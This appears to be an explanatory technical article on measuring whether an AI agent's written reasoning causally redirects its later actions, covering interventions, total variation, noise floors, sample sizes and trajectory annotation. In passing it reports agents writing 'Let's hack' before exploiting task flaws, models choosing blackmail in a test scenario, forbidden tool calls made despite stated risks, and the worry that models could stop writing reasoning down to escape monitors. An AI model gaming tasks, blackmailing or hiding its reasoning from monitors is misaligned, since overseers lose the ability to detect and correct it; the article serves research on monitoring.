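# Measuring whether reasoning tokens redirect an AI agent during a task

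## What it means for reasoning to redirect an agent

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action and receiving the result. The task might be fixing a bug or planning a trip, and the actions include running a command, opening a file or sending a search query. Before they act, most current agents also write text that compares options, identifies mistakes and states what they will do next. Developers call this text "reasoning", "thinking" or "chain of thought".

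A language model can write a sentence about a choice whether or not the sentence influenced that choice. If an agent writes that it should check the log and then checks it, it might have done so without writing that. Reasoning is *functional* when removing or changing it alters what the agent does, and *decorative* when it reads like deliberation but has little or no effect. The distinction matters because developers increasingly hope to catch misbehaving agents by reading what they write. A *redirect* is a change in the distribution of an agent's later actions that its reasoning text causes. The definition refers to a distribution because the same agent, started twice from the same point, will often act differently by chance.

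### The agent loop

An agent works in turns. At turn t, the model receives a context x_t, which contains its instructions, the task and whatever the surrounding software has kept from earlier turns. The model samples a reasoning block r_t, which may be empty, from p(r | x_t), and then an action a_t from p(a | x_t, r_t). The environment, such as a file system, website or test suite, returns an observation o_t. The trajectory is the ordered record of all turns.

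Writing r_t does nothing to the environment. No file changes because the model wrote a sentence. Any influence has to run through the context, and how far it reaches depends on how the software builds the next one:

- x_{t+1} = (x_t, r_t, a_t, o_t) if it keeps the reasoning
- x_{t+1} = (x_t, a_t, o_t) if it deletes the reasoning

When reasoning is deleted, r_t can affect later turns only through the command a_t and its output o_t. If two different reasoning blocks lead to the same command and output, the distribution over the agent's future is the same after either. When reasoning is retained, r_t stays in the model's context and can affect what the agent does twenty turns later, even if it made no difference when the model wrote it.

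Models differ in whether they keep reasoning from earlier turns. The chat templates of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, two model families with downloadable weights, delete it by default, as Mouseli and Moayedi note in *Computation, Not Memory* (2026). Claude models from Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 onward keep it from all earlier turns, according to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation. Z.ai's *Thinking mode* states that GLM models from GLM-5.4 onward keep it by default, while the default for older GLM models depends on which endpoint the developer calls. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes GPT-5.5's reasoning as discarded between the steps of a conversation, but urges developers to pass it back during a run of function calls. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes a setting, available on some models, that carries reasoning forward from all earlier turns.

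Anthropic counts a whole run of tool calls as one "assistant turn", whereas a turn as defined above ends with each observation. An older Claude model that keeps "only the turn in progress" therefore retains its reasoning throughout a long stretch of uninterrupted work and loses it when the user sends the next message.

The text an agent conditions on can also differ from the text people read. Anthropic and OpenAI don't return raw reasoning to developers, but offer a summary instead. At Anthropic, a separate model writes the summary, so the agent never sees the text its overseer reads. Anthropic also requires developers to send reasoning blocks back unedited, so outsiders cannot simply rewrite a block and see how the agent's behavior changes. This is one reason so many experiments of this kind use open-weight models.

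### Four roles for one sentence

Suppose a coding agent runs a test suite and one test fails. The agent writes "wait, the bug is in the parser", then opens the parser's source file and edits it. The sentence it wrote could have played at least four roles.

The reasoning could have been computation that the action needed. Suppose an error message points to a formatting module, and tracing the fault to the parser takes several steps. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that a result from a late layer can get back to the early layers only if the model writes it out as a token. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, and without that text the agent in this example would edit the formatter instead of the parser.

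The sentence could have been a note for later turns. The agent would have opened the parser anyway, but when a second test fails a dozen turns later, it returns to the parser because the sentence is still in its context.

A reasoning sentence can also be a plan. For example, the parser and the lexer (the component that feeds it) may look about equally suspect, so the model could start with either. If it happens to write "parser", it edits the parser, but it would have edited the lexer if it had written "lexer" instead. Writing the sentence took no difficult reasoning, but it determined which component the model edited.

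Finally, the reasoning could have been narration. In this case, the error message gave the parser file and line number, and the model would have gone there without any reasoning. Even the "wait" would not mark a change of mind.

| Role | Next action if the sentence is missing | Later turns if the sentence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Usually an edit to the wrong file | Differ, because the action differed |
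| Note | The same edit | Differ, if the software keeps reasoning |
| Plan | Parser or lexer, about evenly | Differ whenever the first edit differs |
| Narration | The same edit | The same |

In all four cases, the transcript shows the same failing test, the same sentence of reasoning and the same edit to the parser. The cases differ only in what would have happened without the sentence, which the transcript doesn't record. Careful reading can suggest what role the sentence played, but establishing it requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing the reasoning, the context or the model's internal state and observing what follows.

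Mouseli and Moayedi, who study agents that must keep track of locked files, draw nearly the same distinctions. In their account, a trace may carry out computation, leave notes, or describe a decision without causing it. Plans should be listed separately because an agent can follow a sentence that took no work to produce. The roles also overlap, since a sentence that only describes a decision at turn 5 can become a note by turn 17.

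Several recent Claude models write short "progress updates" between tool calls. Anthropic describes these as notes for the person watching the agent rather than as reasoning, but under one display setting they look the same as summaries of reasoning. Developers also pass the updates back to the model, so they could affect what the agent does in a later turn.

### Influence, faithfulness, legibility and monitorability

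People ask several different things of an agent's reasoning, often under the single word "faithful".

Causal influence is whether changing r_t changes the distribution of a_t or of later actions. Faithfulness is how accurately the text describes the process that produced the action. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the text. Monitorability is how well a reader can use the text to detect or predict a particular property of the agent's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating on a test. Monitorability depends on both the property and the reader. For example, the same text might help a reader detect a hidden goal but not a coding mistake.

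Influence and faithfulness are separate properties, and reasoning can have either one without the other. Suppose the user has complained that the parser was always flaky, and the agent relies on that remark. It writes "the error message points to the parser", which is false, and edits the parser. If the agent would have gone to the lexer half the time with that sentence deleted, the sentence influenced the action, even though it gives the wrong reason. Now suppose the error message does name the parser, and the agent writes "the error message names the parser, so I'll open it". That sentence accurately explains the choice, but the agent would have made the same choice without it.

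Researchers disagree about whether the reasoning in the second example is faithful. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adopts a definition in which faithful reasoning "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", and states that reasoning produced after the conclusion was settled can still be faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also requires influence, so each step must be causally relevant and the conclusion must depend on the reasoning. It further requires the text to disclose every critical cause and, less strictly, the logic to be sound. Under this definition, an accurate account that had no influence on the conclusion is not faithful. The narrower usage of Lanham and colleagues seems better suited to agents because it lets influence and accuracy be measured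 separately. Both papers agree that text can change an answer without explaining it.

*Beyond Semantics* reports on transformers trained to write out the steps of A*, a search algorithm, before giving a solution. Training on correct steps improved results over training on solutions alone, but training on corrupted steps, unrelated to the problem at hand, did about as well and sometimes better. Intermediate text can therefore accompany better answers even when its content is unrelated to the problem. This finding concerns what helps in training and does not isolate what the tokens contribute when the model answers. The models were also trained specifically for this task and were not agents.

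Legibility is the easiest of the four to mistake for the others, since fluent text looks like an explanation. Barez and colleagues describe a model that writes 16 for the length of a triangle's side and later uses the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. Every line is readable, but following the steps literally gives a different answer. They also had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and about 22% relied on the text as an account of the model's internal computation.

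Reasoning can remain monitorable even when it is quite unfaithful. Korbak and colleagues list agents that wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their task. A monitor that spots the phrase is useful even if the phrase did not influence the agent's actions. Without that influence, though, monitoring is less dependable in future cases. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks on which a model *needs* to write its reasoning down from tasks on which it merely *tends* to. They regard monitoring that relies on the tendency as less robust, because a model could stop writing its reasoning down without performing worse.

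A mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action does not by itself show that the reasoning had no effect. *Mind the GAP* (2026) defines a signal for cases in which an agent's reasoning explicitly mentions a risk and the agent makes the forbidden tool call anyway. The warning did not stop the call, but it may have made the call less likely, and a single run cannot show whether it did. A match is also weak evidence that the reasoning mattered. In the agents that *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) examines, actions generally followed the stated decision, and the break came earlier, between the reasoning and the conclusion the agent drew from it. If an agent writes "I'll edit the parser" and then edits the parser, the reasoning before that sentence may still have had no effect.

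### History

Interleaving reasoning with actions goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which treated a thought as an extra kind of action that changes only the context and returns no observation. With the language model PaLM-540B, the best ReAct prompt solved 71% of games in a text-based household simulator, against 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. In one failed trajectory, a person edited two thoughts, and the agent then changed course and succeeded. This is an early example of redirecting an agent by editing its reasoning, but it is only one case. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later disputed the source of the gains, attributing them to the close similarity between the example tasks in the prompt and the test task.

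Doubts about models' explanations came from work on question answering. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 chose that letter more often, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their written explanations, the models never mentioned the pattern and instead justified the wrong answers.

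Lanham and colleagues then intervened on the reasoning. Their model, with 175 billion parameters, answered questions from eight multiple-choice tasks after about four sentences of reasoning on average. They cut the reasoning short, inserted a mistake and let the model continue, paraphrased it, or replaced it with dots. Dots did not improve accuracy and paraphrasing reduced it almost not at all, so neither extra processing time nor a code hidden in the wording explained the benefit of reasoning. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three science tasks, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems. How much the answers depended on the reasoning also had little to do with how much it improved accuracy. On a logic task, reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other task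 except algebra. A gain in success rate like ReAct's is therefore a poor measure of how much an agent's actions depend on what it writes.

### Why single-answer tests do not carry over

Korbak and colleagues observe that tests of faithfulness have mostly used simple question answering. Such a test has one question, one piece of reasoning and one answer, and it checks whether the answer changes. An agent's trajectory departs from this design in several ways.

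New observations during a task can give an agent the same information as its earlier reasoning. Suppose a researcher deletes the parser sentence, and the agent edits the lexer, reruns the test, sees the same failure, undoes the edit and fixes the parser three turns later than it otherwise would have. The final patch is identical, so a researcher who compared only end results would class the sentence as decorative, even though deleting it delayed the fix. Earlier reasoning can also become wrong as the task goes on. "The bug is in the parser" may be true at turn 4 and false at turn 9, after a colleague has merged a fix, and the agent has to notice the change while the old sentence is still in its context.

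The importance of a change in an agent's action depends on whether the resulting error can be undone, as well as on how strongly the reasoning text influenced the action. A small shift in the probability of deleting the only copy of a database may matter more than a large shift in the probability of a mistaken edit that one command can revert. This difference doesn't arise in multiple-choice tests, where every wrong answer counts the same.

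Reasoning can also affect actions later in the task. If a sentence served as a note for later use, the next action is the same with or without it, and a test that checks only that action will miss the effect. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) raises the related worry that agents store unfaithful reasoning in memory and carry it into later decisions. Repetition also hides effects. If the agent has written the same conclusion in three earlier blocks, deleting one of them may change nothing, even though the conclusion guides the agent's work.

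Once an edit to the reasoning changes one action, the original and edited runs receive different observations. Turn 9 of the edited run may involve files that the original run never opened, so it has no matching turn in the original. Measuring the edit's effect therefore requires comparing the distributions of possible continuations from the two versions of the reasoning.

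## Choosing the comparison and allowing for chance

Before comparing distributions of actions, a researcher has to decide which behavior to record, when two actions count as the same, and what to replace the original reasoning with. These choices can change a measured redirect from large to zero, so it is best to settle them before looking at any results.

### Which behavior to record

The simplest outcome to compare is the agent's next action. Both versions of the agent start from the same saved context, so any difference in that action comes from the reasoning or from chance. It also helps to record which action became most probable. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) gave an agent faulty tool results and tracked its most probable next action. After one kind of fault, that action became a re-read of existing data in 16 of 28 cases. After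 another, 9 of 15 changes were to an action that writes data. Counting changes alone would miss this difference, which matters because a mistaken write can do more damage than a repeated read.

Detecting the effect of a note requires an outcome that covers several turns. The kind of work the agent is doing is easier to compare over that span than its raw actions, because the runs with and without the note soon have different files open. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) labels each action of a coding agent as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (mostly bookkeeping). With such labels, a researcher could test whether the agent checks its fix within ten turns more often when the note is present.

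Users care most about task success, but looking only at success can miss changes along the way, as with the delayed parser fix. Sahoo and colleagues classed 10.7% of 1,136 passing runs on a coding benchmark as "lucky", meaning that the agent succeeded through blind retries, missing checks or similar disorder. The exact share depends on a cutoff score they tuned on a pilot set.

The size of an effect can also differ between outcomes within one experiment. In the locked-files task of Mouseli and Moayedi, keeping earlier reasoning in the context cut Qwen3.5-9B's rule-breaking only from 4.8% to 3.4% of attempted moves and deletions, but raised its task success by about 13 percentage points. Whether a change appears to make an agent safer can also depend on whether violations are reported as a share of attempts or as a count. In the same paper, giving Qwen3-8B a correct table of which files were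 locked, in place of reasoning, cut violations from 49% to 32% of attempts. But the model also attempted more than twice as many moves, so the number of violations rose from 21 to 32 over the same 400 prompts.

### When two actions count as the same

One run might search the code with `grep` while another makes the same search with `rg`. Comparing the exact text of the commands would count this as a changed action. Sahoo and colleagues count such commands as the same action, and do the same for some reads of overlapping parts of a file.

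Matching only the tool's name is too loose, since it would treat editing the parser and editing the lexer as the same action. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried both rules when using the consistency of an agent's actions to predict whether it would succeed. In a household simulator, "go to" made up 41–60% of all steps, so the agent's decision was mostly about where to go, and including the destination improved the predictions. In an environment with around 200 distinct commands, the names already carried most of the information, and ignoring the arguments did slightly better. Predicting success differs from detecting redirects, but the result is a good reason to choose the matching rule separately for each task.

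Any rule that compares only the text of two actions will misjudge some pairs. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that two different database queries can return the same result, and that identical calls can return different results if the environment changes in between. One alternative is to have a language model judge the pair. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) use a classifier that scores a pair of actions 0 if each implies the other, 1 if they contradict, and 0.5 otherwise. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* cautions that standard classifiers of this type don't supply the task-specific rule needed to compare actions. Where researchers can copy the environment, a safer test is to run both actions from the same state and compare the resulting files and outputs.

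### What to compare the reasoning with

Removing the whole reasoning block tests whether the agent needed to reason at this point, but it is a drastic change because it removes the content, the extra computation and the usual format all at once. Mouseli and Moayedi acknowledge that their version does not hold computation fixed, so they added a condition with as many dots as the original reasoning had tokens, which restores the length without the content. Another condition used fluent, on-topic reasoning that the model had written for a different episode with other locks.

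To test whether an agent follows what its reasoning says, researchers can substitute different reasoning. This comparison needs a control edit, because a model may react to any change in the text, whatever the new text says. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) describes DeepThinkVLA, a robot-control model that writes reasoning before it moves. When the researchers inverted the action stated in that reasoning, the gripper command differed from the original run in 18.8% of the edited segments. Replacing the reasoning with gibberish changed the command more often, so the 18.8% figure is not good evidence that the inverted text redirected the model.

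Deleting one part of the reasoning tests whether that part matters given everything that remains, including any repeats of the same conclusion. If the part is replaced instead, the result can depend on the replacement text. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that handwritten substitutes for a sentence had little effect on how often models chose blackmail in a test scenario, while substitutes that the model generated at that point had much larger effects.

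Researchers should therefore use different experiments to test whether an agent needs to think and whether a particular sentence steered it. Either experiment could give a null result even when the other finds a large effect.

### Measuring the size of a redirect

Let P(a) be the probability that the agent takes action a with the original reasoning, and Q(a) the probability with the comparison text. A natural measure of the redirect is the total variation distance:

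TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_a |P(a) − Q(a)|

The sum runs over all actions. The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they share no action. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two conditions give to the same set of actions. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) applies the same measure to single answers, comparing a model's predictions before and after someone inserts a word into the question.

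Here is a constructed example in which the coding agent has three possible next actions.

| Next action | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the parser | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Rerun the tests | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Edit the lexer | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The differences are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 0.8. Half of that is 0.4, so reasoning moves 40% of the probability, all of it toward the parser.

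The distance depends on the matching rule. If "edit a file" counts as one action, the distributions become 0.8 and 0.2 with reasoning and 0.5 and 0.5 without it, and the distance falls to 0.3. Merging actions can lower the distance but never raise it. If every edit with different wording counts as a separate action, two small samples may have no actions in common, and the estimated distance is then 1 even if the reasoning had no effect.

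The result also depends on whether the agent writes fresh reasoning in every run or receives one fixed block each time. Suppose the parser and the lexer look equally suspect, and the agent edits whichever one its reasoning names. It edits the parser half the time with fresh reasoning and half the time with no reasoning, so the distance between those two conditions is 0, even though the fresh reasoning determines which one it edits. If the two conditions are instead a fixed block that names the parser and a fixed block that names the lexer, the distance is 1, because the agent always edits the parser in the first and the lexer in the second.

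### The noise floor

Running the agent once with its reasoning and once without, at many decision points, and counting how often the action changes can overstate the effect of reasoning, because two runs can also differ by chance. In the example, the two runs take the same action with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.33, so they differ 67% of the time.

But two runs that both have reasoning choose the same action with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, so they differ 46% of the time. This 46% is the noise floor. Even if reasoning had no effect, 46% of actions would count as "changed" by its removal under the shortcut.

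Subtracting the floor is better than ignoring it, but subtracting only one condition's floor can still give a misleading result. Suppose an agent with reasoning picks the parser or the lexer with equal probability, and an agent without it always picks the parser. Runs from the two conditions differ half the time. Two runs with reasoning also differ half the time, so subtracting the reasoning condition's floor gives zero, although the total variation distance is 0.5.

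Subtracting the average of both floors corrects this. In the three-action example, two runs without reasoning differ 62% of the time, so the average floor is 54% and the excess is 13 percentage points. In general, the excess equals ½ Σ_a (P(a) − Q(a))², which is zero only when the distributions match. The excess of 0.13 and the total variation of 0.4 describe the same redirect on different scales.

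The floor can vary a lot within a single task. Ma and colleagues ran one model ten times on the task of putting a saltshaker on a cabinet, and it succeeded every time. At the first step, the model looked around in five runs and walked straight to a countertop in the other five, so a random pair of runs differed 56% of the time. Later, it reached the same countertop in all ten runs and took identical actions from there. A researcher who measured the floor only at the start would badly overestimate it for the end of the task.

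Small differences between runs accumulate over a trajectory. Abichandani and colleagues define a distance that adds up the disagreements between two independent runs from the same state, giving later turns less weight. Unlike an ordinary distance, it is above zero between a state and itself whenever the agent's behavior varies, so it provides a noise floor for trajectories. But it pairs actions by turn number, so one extra file read can shift every later action and make two runs doing the same work appear to disagree. Ma and colleagues avoid this by comparing actions only where both runs have reached an equivalent state.

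Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable next token, does not make repeated runs identical. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 trajectories on a coding benchmark and found that runs still diverged at temperature zero because of small numerical differences in how the hardware and software compute each token. In one pair, the text was identical for 93 tokens, then one run continued "Let me search" and failed the task, while the other continued "Let me check" and succeeded. The change of word may have caused the different outcomes, but the runs may also have diverged again later. Distinguishing these possibilities would take many continuations from each wording instead of one.

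Temperature zero also distorts the measurement. In the three-action example, if each action is a single token, then with reasoning the agent would always edit the parser, and without it the agent would always rerun the tests. The distance would jump from 0.4 to 1. If reasoning had raised the probability of editing the parser from 0.55 to 0.9, the distance would drop to zero, because the agent would edit the parser either way. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, since this changes the behavior under study and can increase the variance between questions.

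An agent might react to extra text whatever it says, so a researcher can add a second floor by inserting a neutral sentence of similar length and measuring how often the agent's behavior changes. A meaningful sentence then has to change the behavior more often than both this placebo rate and the ordinary noise floor. Both sentences should go in at the same point, because an agent's preferences can be less stable early in its reasoning. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut an agent's reasoning short at many points and made it choose a move immediately. From one cut to the next, the preferred move changed 13.3% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning, but only 1.9% in the last tenth.

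An easy way to check the whole procedure is to run it on two samples from the same condition. If it finds a redirect, the procedure is at fault. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test.

### How many runs, and how to count them

For an action with probability p, the standard error of the probability estimated from n independent runs is √(p(1 − p)/n). The table applies this formula to the parser edit, whose probability differs by 0.4 between the two conditions. The last column gives the average total variation a researcher would measure if both conditions had the same distribution as the agent with reasoning.

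| Runs per condition | 95% margin on the difference of 0.4 | Average distance measured when nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50 | ±0.18 | 0.09 |
| 200 | ±0.09 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | ±0.04 | 0.02 |

With ten runs per condition, a redirect of 0.4 is barely distinguishable from none. Fifty runs are enough to see it clearly, but not to measure it precisely. A researcher needs about 21 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 0.7 to 0.3, but about 350 for a shift from 0.7 to 0.6. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, automates these calculations.

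Detecting changes in task success also takes large samples. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point change in success rate takes about nine complete runs of their 500-task benchmark per agent, and detecting a one-point change takes 36.

The last column of the table shows a bias that more decision points won't remove. Total variation cannot be negative, so chance differences push the estimate up. If a researcher takes ten runs at each of a thousand points where reasoning has no effect, the average distance still comes out near 0.2, with a misleadingly narrow error bar. Pairwise agreement doesn't have this bias. Ma and colleagues prove that the average agreement between independent runs is an unbiased estimate of Σ P(a)², however few runs there are. The excess over both floors is therefore the better statistic for an average over many decision points, though total variation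 is easier to interpret at a few heavily sampled points.

When the aim is an average over a population of decisions, extra runs at each decision point soon add little precision. In Miller's example, where scores are yes-or-no and question difficulty is evenly spread, collecting four answers per question instead of one halves the variance, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining variance comes from which questions were in the set. Using the same decision points in both conditions and analyzing the differences point by point also helps, because variation that affects both conditions cancels out.

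Decisions from the same trajectory should not be counted as independent evidence, because they share a task, a codebase and any misunderstanding the agent developed early on. Suppose a study has 1,000 decisions, ten from each of 100 trajectories, and outcomes within a trajectory have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the average is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times what it would be if the decisions were independent, so the 1,000 decisions carry as much information as about 270 independent ones. Miller found a similar problem on a reading test with several questions per passage, where the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

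Mouseli and Moayedi resample whole episodes when they compute confidence intervals. For paired comparisons, they add up the differences within each episode, repeatedly flip the signs of these totals at random, and check how often the result is at least as large as the one they observed. An agent study should report the number of trajectories as prominently as the number of decisions.

### A poker study and its instruments

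All of this assumes that the researcher can tell what the agent concluded and what it did. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Yufeng Wang shows how badly researchers can get this wrong. Wang had language models play Texas Hold'em against each other and split the path from reasoning to action into two steps, one from the reasoning to the agent's stated conclusion and the other from that conclusion to its move.

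To check whether an agent's move matched its conclusion, Wang compared two ways of reading the conclusion. The first was a program that searched the free text for phrases such as "best to call" and took the last match. By this measure, Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted its conclusion 26.4% of the time. The second was an explicit line in which the agent had to write its decision, which gave a mismatch rate of 0.7%. The phrase search failed because players mention options they go on to reject, as in "I could call here, but raising is stronger". It also found no usable conclusion in about half of Haiku's responses.

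The size of Haiku's drop is somewhat uncertain because the two figures probably come from different prompts. The confidence interval around the 0.7% implies roughly 1,900 decisions, but Haiku made only 387 under the prompt that asked for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The main finding doesn't depend on Haiku, since Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's mismatch fell from 22.0% to 1.8% and its figures are consistent with a single set of decisions. DeepSeek-Reasoner had a mismatch of 1.4%, but only 62% of its responses contained the decision line.

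To study how the agents reached their conclusions, Wang had each one give a more structured answer: its equity (its estimated chance of winning), the pot odds (the share of the final pot it would have to pay to stay in), a rule and a decision. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. A program simulated each hand 500 times and supplied an independent equity estimate and a reference move.

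Haiku matched the reference move in 62.1% of 1,928 decisions. Among the 653 errors that Wang could analyze, 38% came from a poor equity estimate and 29% were borderline. In the remaining 33% (218 cases), the estimate was reasonable and the rule was correct, but the decision didn't follow from them. In one case, Haiku wrote an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167 and restated the rule, which required a raise, but then called because the hand had "marginal strength".

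Of these 218 misapplications, 99.5% were risk-averse. Wang argues that plain arithmetic failure would produce errors in both directions, and supports this by showing that telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut misapplications from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. That is good evidence that hedging contributes, but the 99.5% is harder to interpret. Raising is the boldest move available, so every departure from a rule that calls for a raise is risk-averse by definition. If the rule called for a raise in most hands, even careless errors would be mostly risk-averse.

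Misapplication also varied by model, accounting for 11.3% of Haiku's decisions but 3.1% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's, whose errors came mostly from poor equity estimates and close calls. Putting the rule in the prompt without asking for written steps did not reliably make agents follow it. With that prompt, Haiku chose the reference move 54.6% of the time, compared with 61.0% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Wang notes that the significance tests overstate the evidence because they treat decisions within a hand as independent, and calls Haiku's differences between prompts only suggestive.

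For measuring redirects, the drop from roughly a quarter to under 2% matters more than the poker task itself, because it shows that a parser error can look exactly like unfaithful reasoning. Using language models as judges doesn't solve this problem. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) ran three classifiers on the same 10,276 cases, and they rated 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7% of them faithful. It is safer to have the agent state its decision in a form that a program can check, and to report how many responses the program could read. However, requiring a decision line may change how the agent reasons.

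Wang's results come from one game with a handful of legal moves, judged against a simple threshold rule. Real poker strategy also depends on position, opponents and later betting, so some of Haiku's "errors" may have been sensible play. Checking a decision against the agent's own stated numbers partly avoids this problem, but the prompt dictated the rule, and the agent may have had reasons it couldn't fit into the four lines. Wang also never changed the reasoning to see whether the move changed with it, so the study measures how well the steps agree, not how much the reasoning influenced the play.

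## Annotating trajectories for changes of strategy and recovered errors

Measuring a redirect takes dozens of runs at a single point, and a long trajectory contains hundreds of sentences that might matter. If an agent takes 40 turns and writes ten sentences in each, running 50 continuations with and without every sentence would take 40,000 runs. An annotator can avoid most of these runs by first reading the trajectory and marking candidate redirects, the places where the reasoning may have changed what the agent did. The annotator sees only one run, so each mark is a guess about cause until someone tests it with an intervention.

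### From a raw log to a list of candidates

An annotator starts by splitting the log into turns. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) split 120 trajectories from three bug-fixing agents into 2,822 turns. RepairAgent and OpenHands store reasoning, actions and results separately. The third agent, AutoCodeRover, has only partly structured logs, so the researchers wrote rules that find each tool call and treat the text before it as reasoning. Mistakes in this step carry over into every later label. For example, if a parser attaches a thought to the wrong action, the agent will appear to contradict itself.

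The next annotation is the function of each turn. A coarse scheme assigns each turn to one stage. The prompt for SWE-agent, a widely used framework for coding agents, lists five stages: explore the code, reproduce the error, edit the code, rerun the test and check edge cases. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model assign each turn to one of these stages.

A finer scheme labels spans of text, because one turn can contain several kinds of work. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents Act-ONOMY, a taxonomy built from 565 descriptions of agent behavior in research papers. It has 10 actions, such as planning, evaluating and reflecting, which divide into 46 subactions and 120 narrower categories. The accompanying software splits a trajectory into turns, finds the spans that indicate a behavior and labels each one. It then consults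 a library of human rulings on ambiguous cases and compiles the labels into a summary and a profile. Every label includes the text that supports it. The paper describes a bug-fixing run with three turning points: the agent confirms the bug at turn 4, tries a different approach at turn 6 and finds the root cause at turn 9.

The result can depend on whether labels apply to whole turns or to spans within them. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) codes agents by their sequence of actions and reports that SWE-agent has no pure planning steps, because its design forces an action every turn. Gao and colleagues labeled spans within turns and found that planning made up a non-trivial share of SWE-agent's trajectories.

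The annotator then marks where the strategy changes. An agent that finishes reading and starts editing may still be following its original plan, so a new kind of action isn't enough to mark a change, and neither is a phrase such as "wait". In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) count a shift only if the text contains a verbal cue and the plan materially changes. They acknowledge that this rule misses changes the model makes without announcing them. For agents, it seems better to record separately whether the text revises the plan and whether the next action departs from the earlier plan. If an agent announces a new approach and then repeats its last command, the annotator records only the revision in the text.

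Finally, the annotator links each change to the text or observation before it. Bouzenia and Pradel labeled about 14,000 pairs of neighboring items, using five kinds of link.

| Link | Labels |
|---|---|
| Reasoning to action in the same turn | Alignment, misalignment |
| Reasoning to the next reasoning | Follow-up, refinement, redundancy, divergence, contradiction |
| Action to the next action | Follow-up, refinement, repetition, divergence |
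| Result to the next reasoning | Follow-up, refinement, misinterpretation, no influence |
| Result to the next action | Informative, triggering, no influence |

Divergence and contradiction between thoughts are natural places to look for redirects. In one OpenHands run, the agent spent six turns reading the code for a file-path field, then switched to reproducing the bug at turn 7. The links from results help assess the rival explanation that new information changed the agent's course and the reasoning only reflected the change.

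Annotators use the label "no influence" when the content of the next thought or action doesn't appear to draw on the result. The result could still have influenced the agent. For example, a search result might rule out a suspicion without leaving any trace in the next command. In RepairAgent's failed runs, annotators gave this label to 6.5% of links from a result to the next action, compared with 0.9% in successful runs.

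Misalignment between reasoning and action was rare, and the researchers associate even single cases with failure. One of RepairAgent's 10 successful trajectories contained a misalignment, compared with 12 of its 30 failed ones. But the failed runs were also longer, averaging 40 turns against 22 for the successful ones, so there were more turns in which a misalignment could occur. Even at the successful runs' rate of 0.8% per turn, about 27% of 40-turn runs would have at least one. The researchers state that their analyses do not establish causality. They also label links only between neighboring items, so the annotations would not connect a note that the agent writes at turn 5 to its use at turn 17.

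### Recovered errors in ReInBench

An agent that recovers from an error must have changed course somehow, so errors are a good place to look for redirects. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReInBench, a dataset for studying this. It contains 1,403 errors across 1,259 trajectories from agents that operate websites and desktop applications.

For each error, annotators record up to three steps. *Onset* is the step where the error first occurs. *Recognition* is the earliest step at which the agent acknowledges the error or acts to correct it. *Recovery* is the earliest step whose observed state meets a criterion that the annotators write for that error, such as the right city appearing in the right field. Recovery applies only to that error, so an agent can recover and still fail its task.

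In one flight search, the agent clicks on the browser's address bar at step 3 instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it enters "SEA" there. By step 5 it has noticed the mistake, and at step 8 it returns to the airline's site to resume the search. An error and any failed attempts to fix it count as one event. If the error comes back after a verified recovery, it counts as a new event.

Two language models, GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, independently annotated every trajectory. Software then checked the format and the order of the steps, and a language model reviewed the cited evidence. Three researchers who study agents each checked every annotation independently. Where the two models' annotations differed, the researchers reread the whole trajectory and relabeled it together until they reached consensus.

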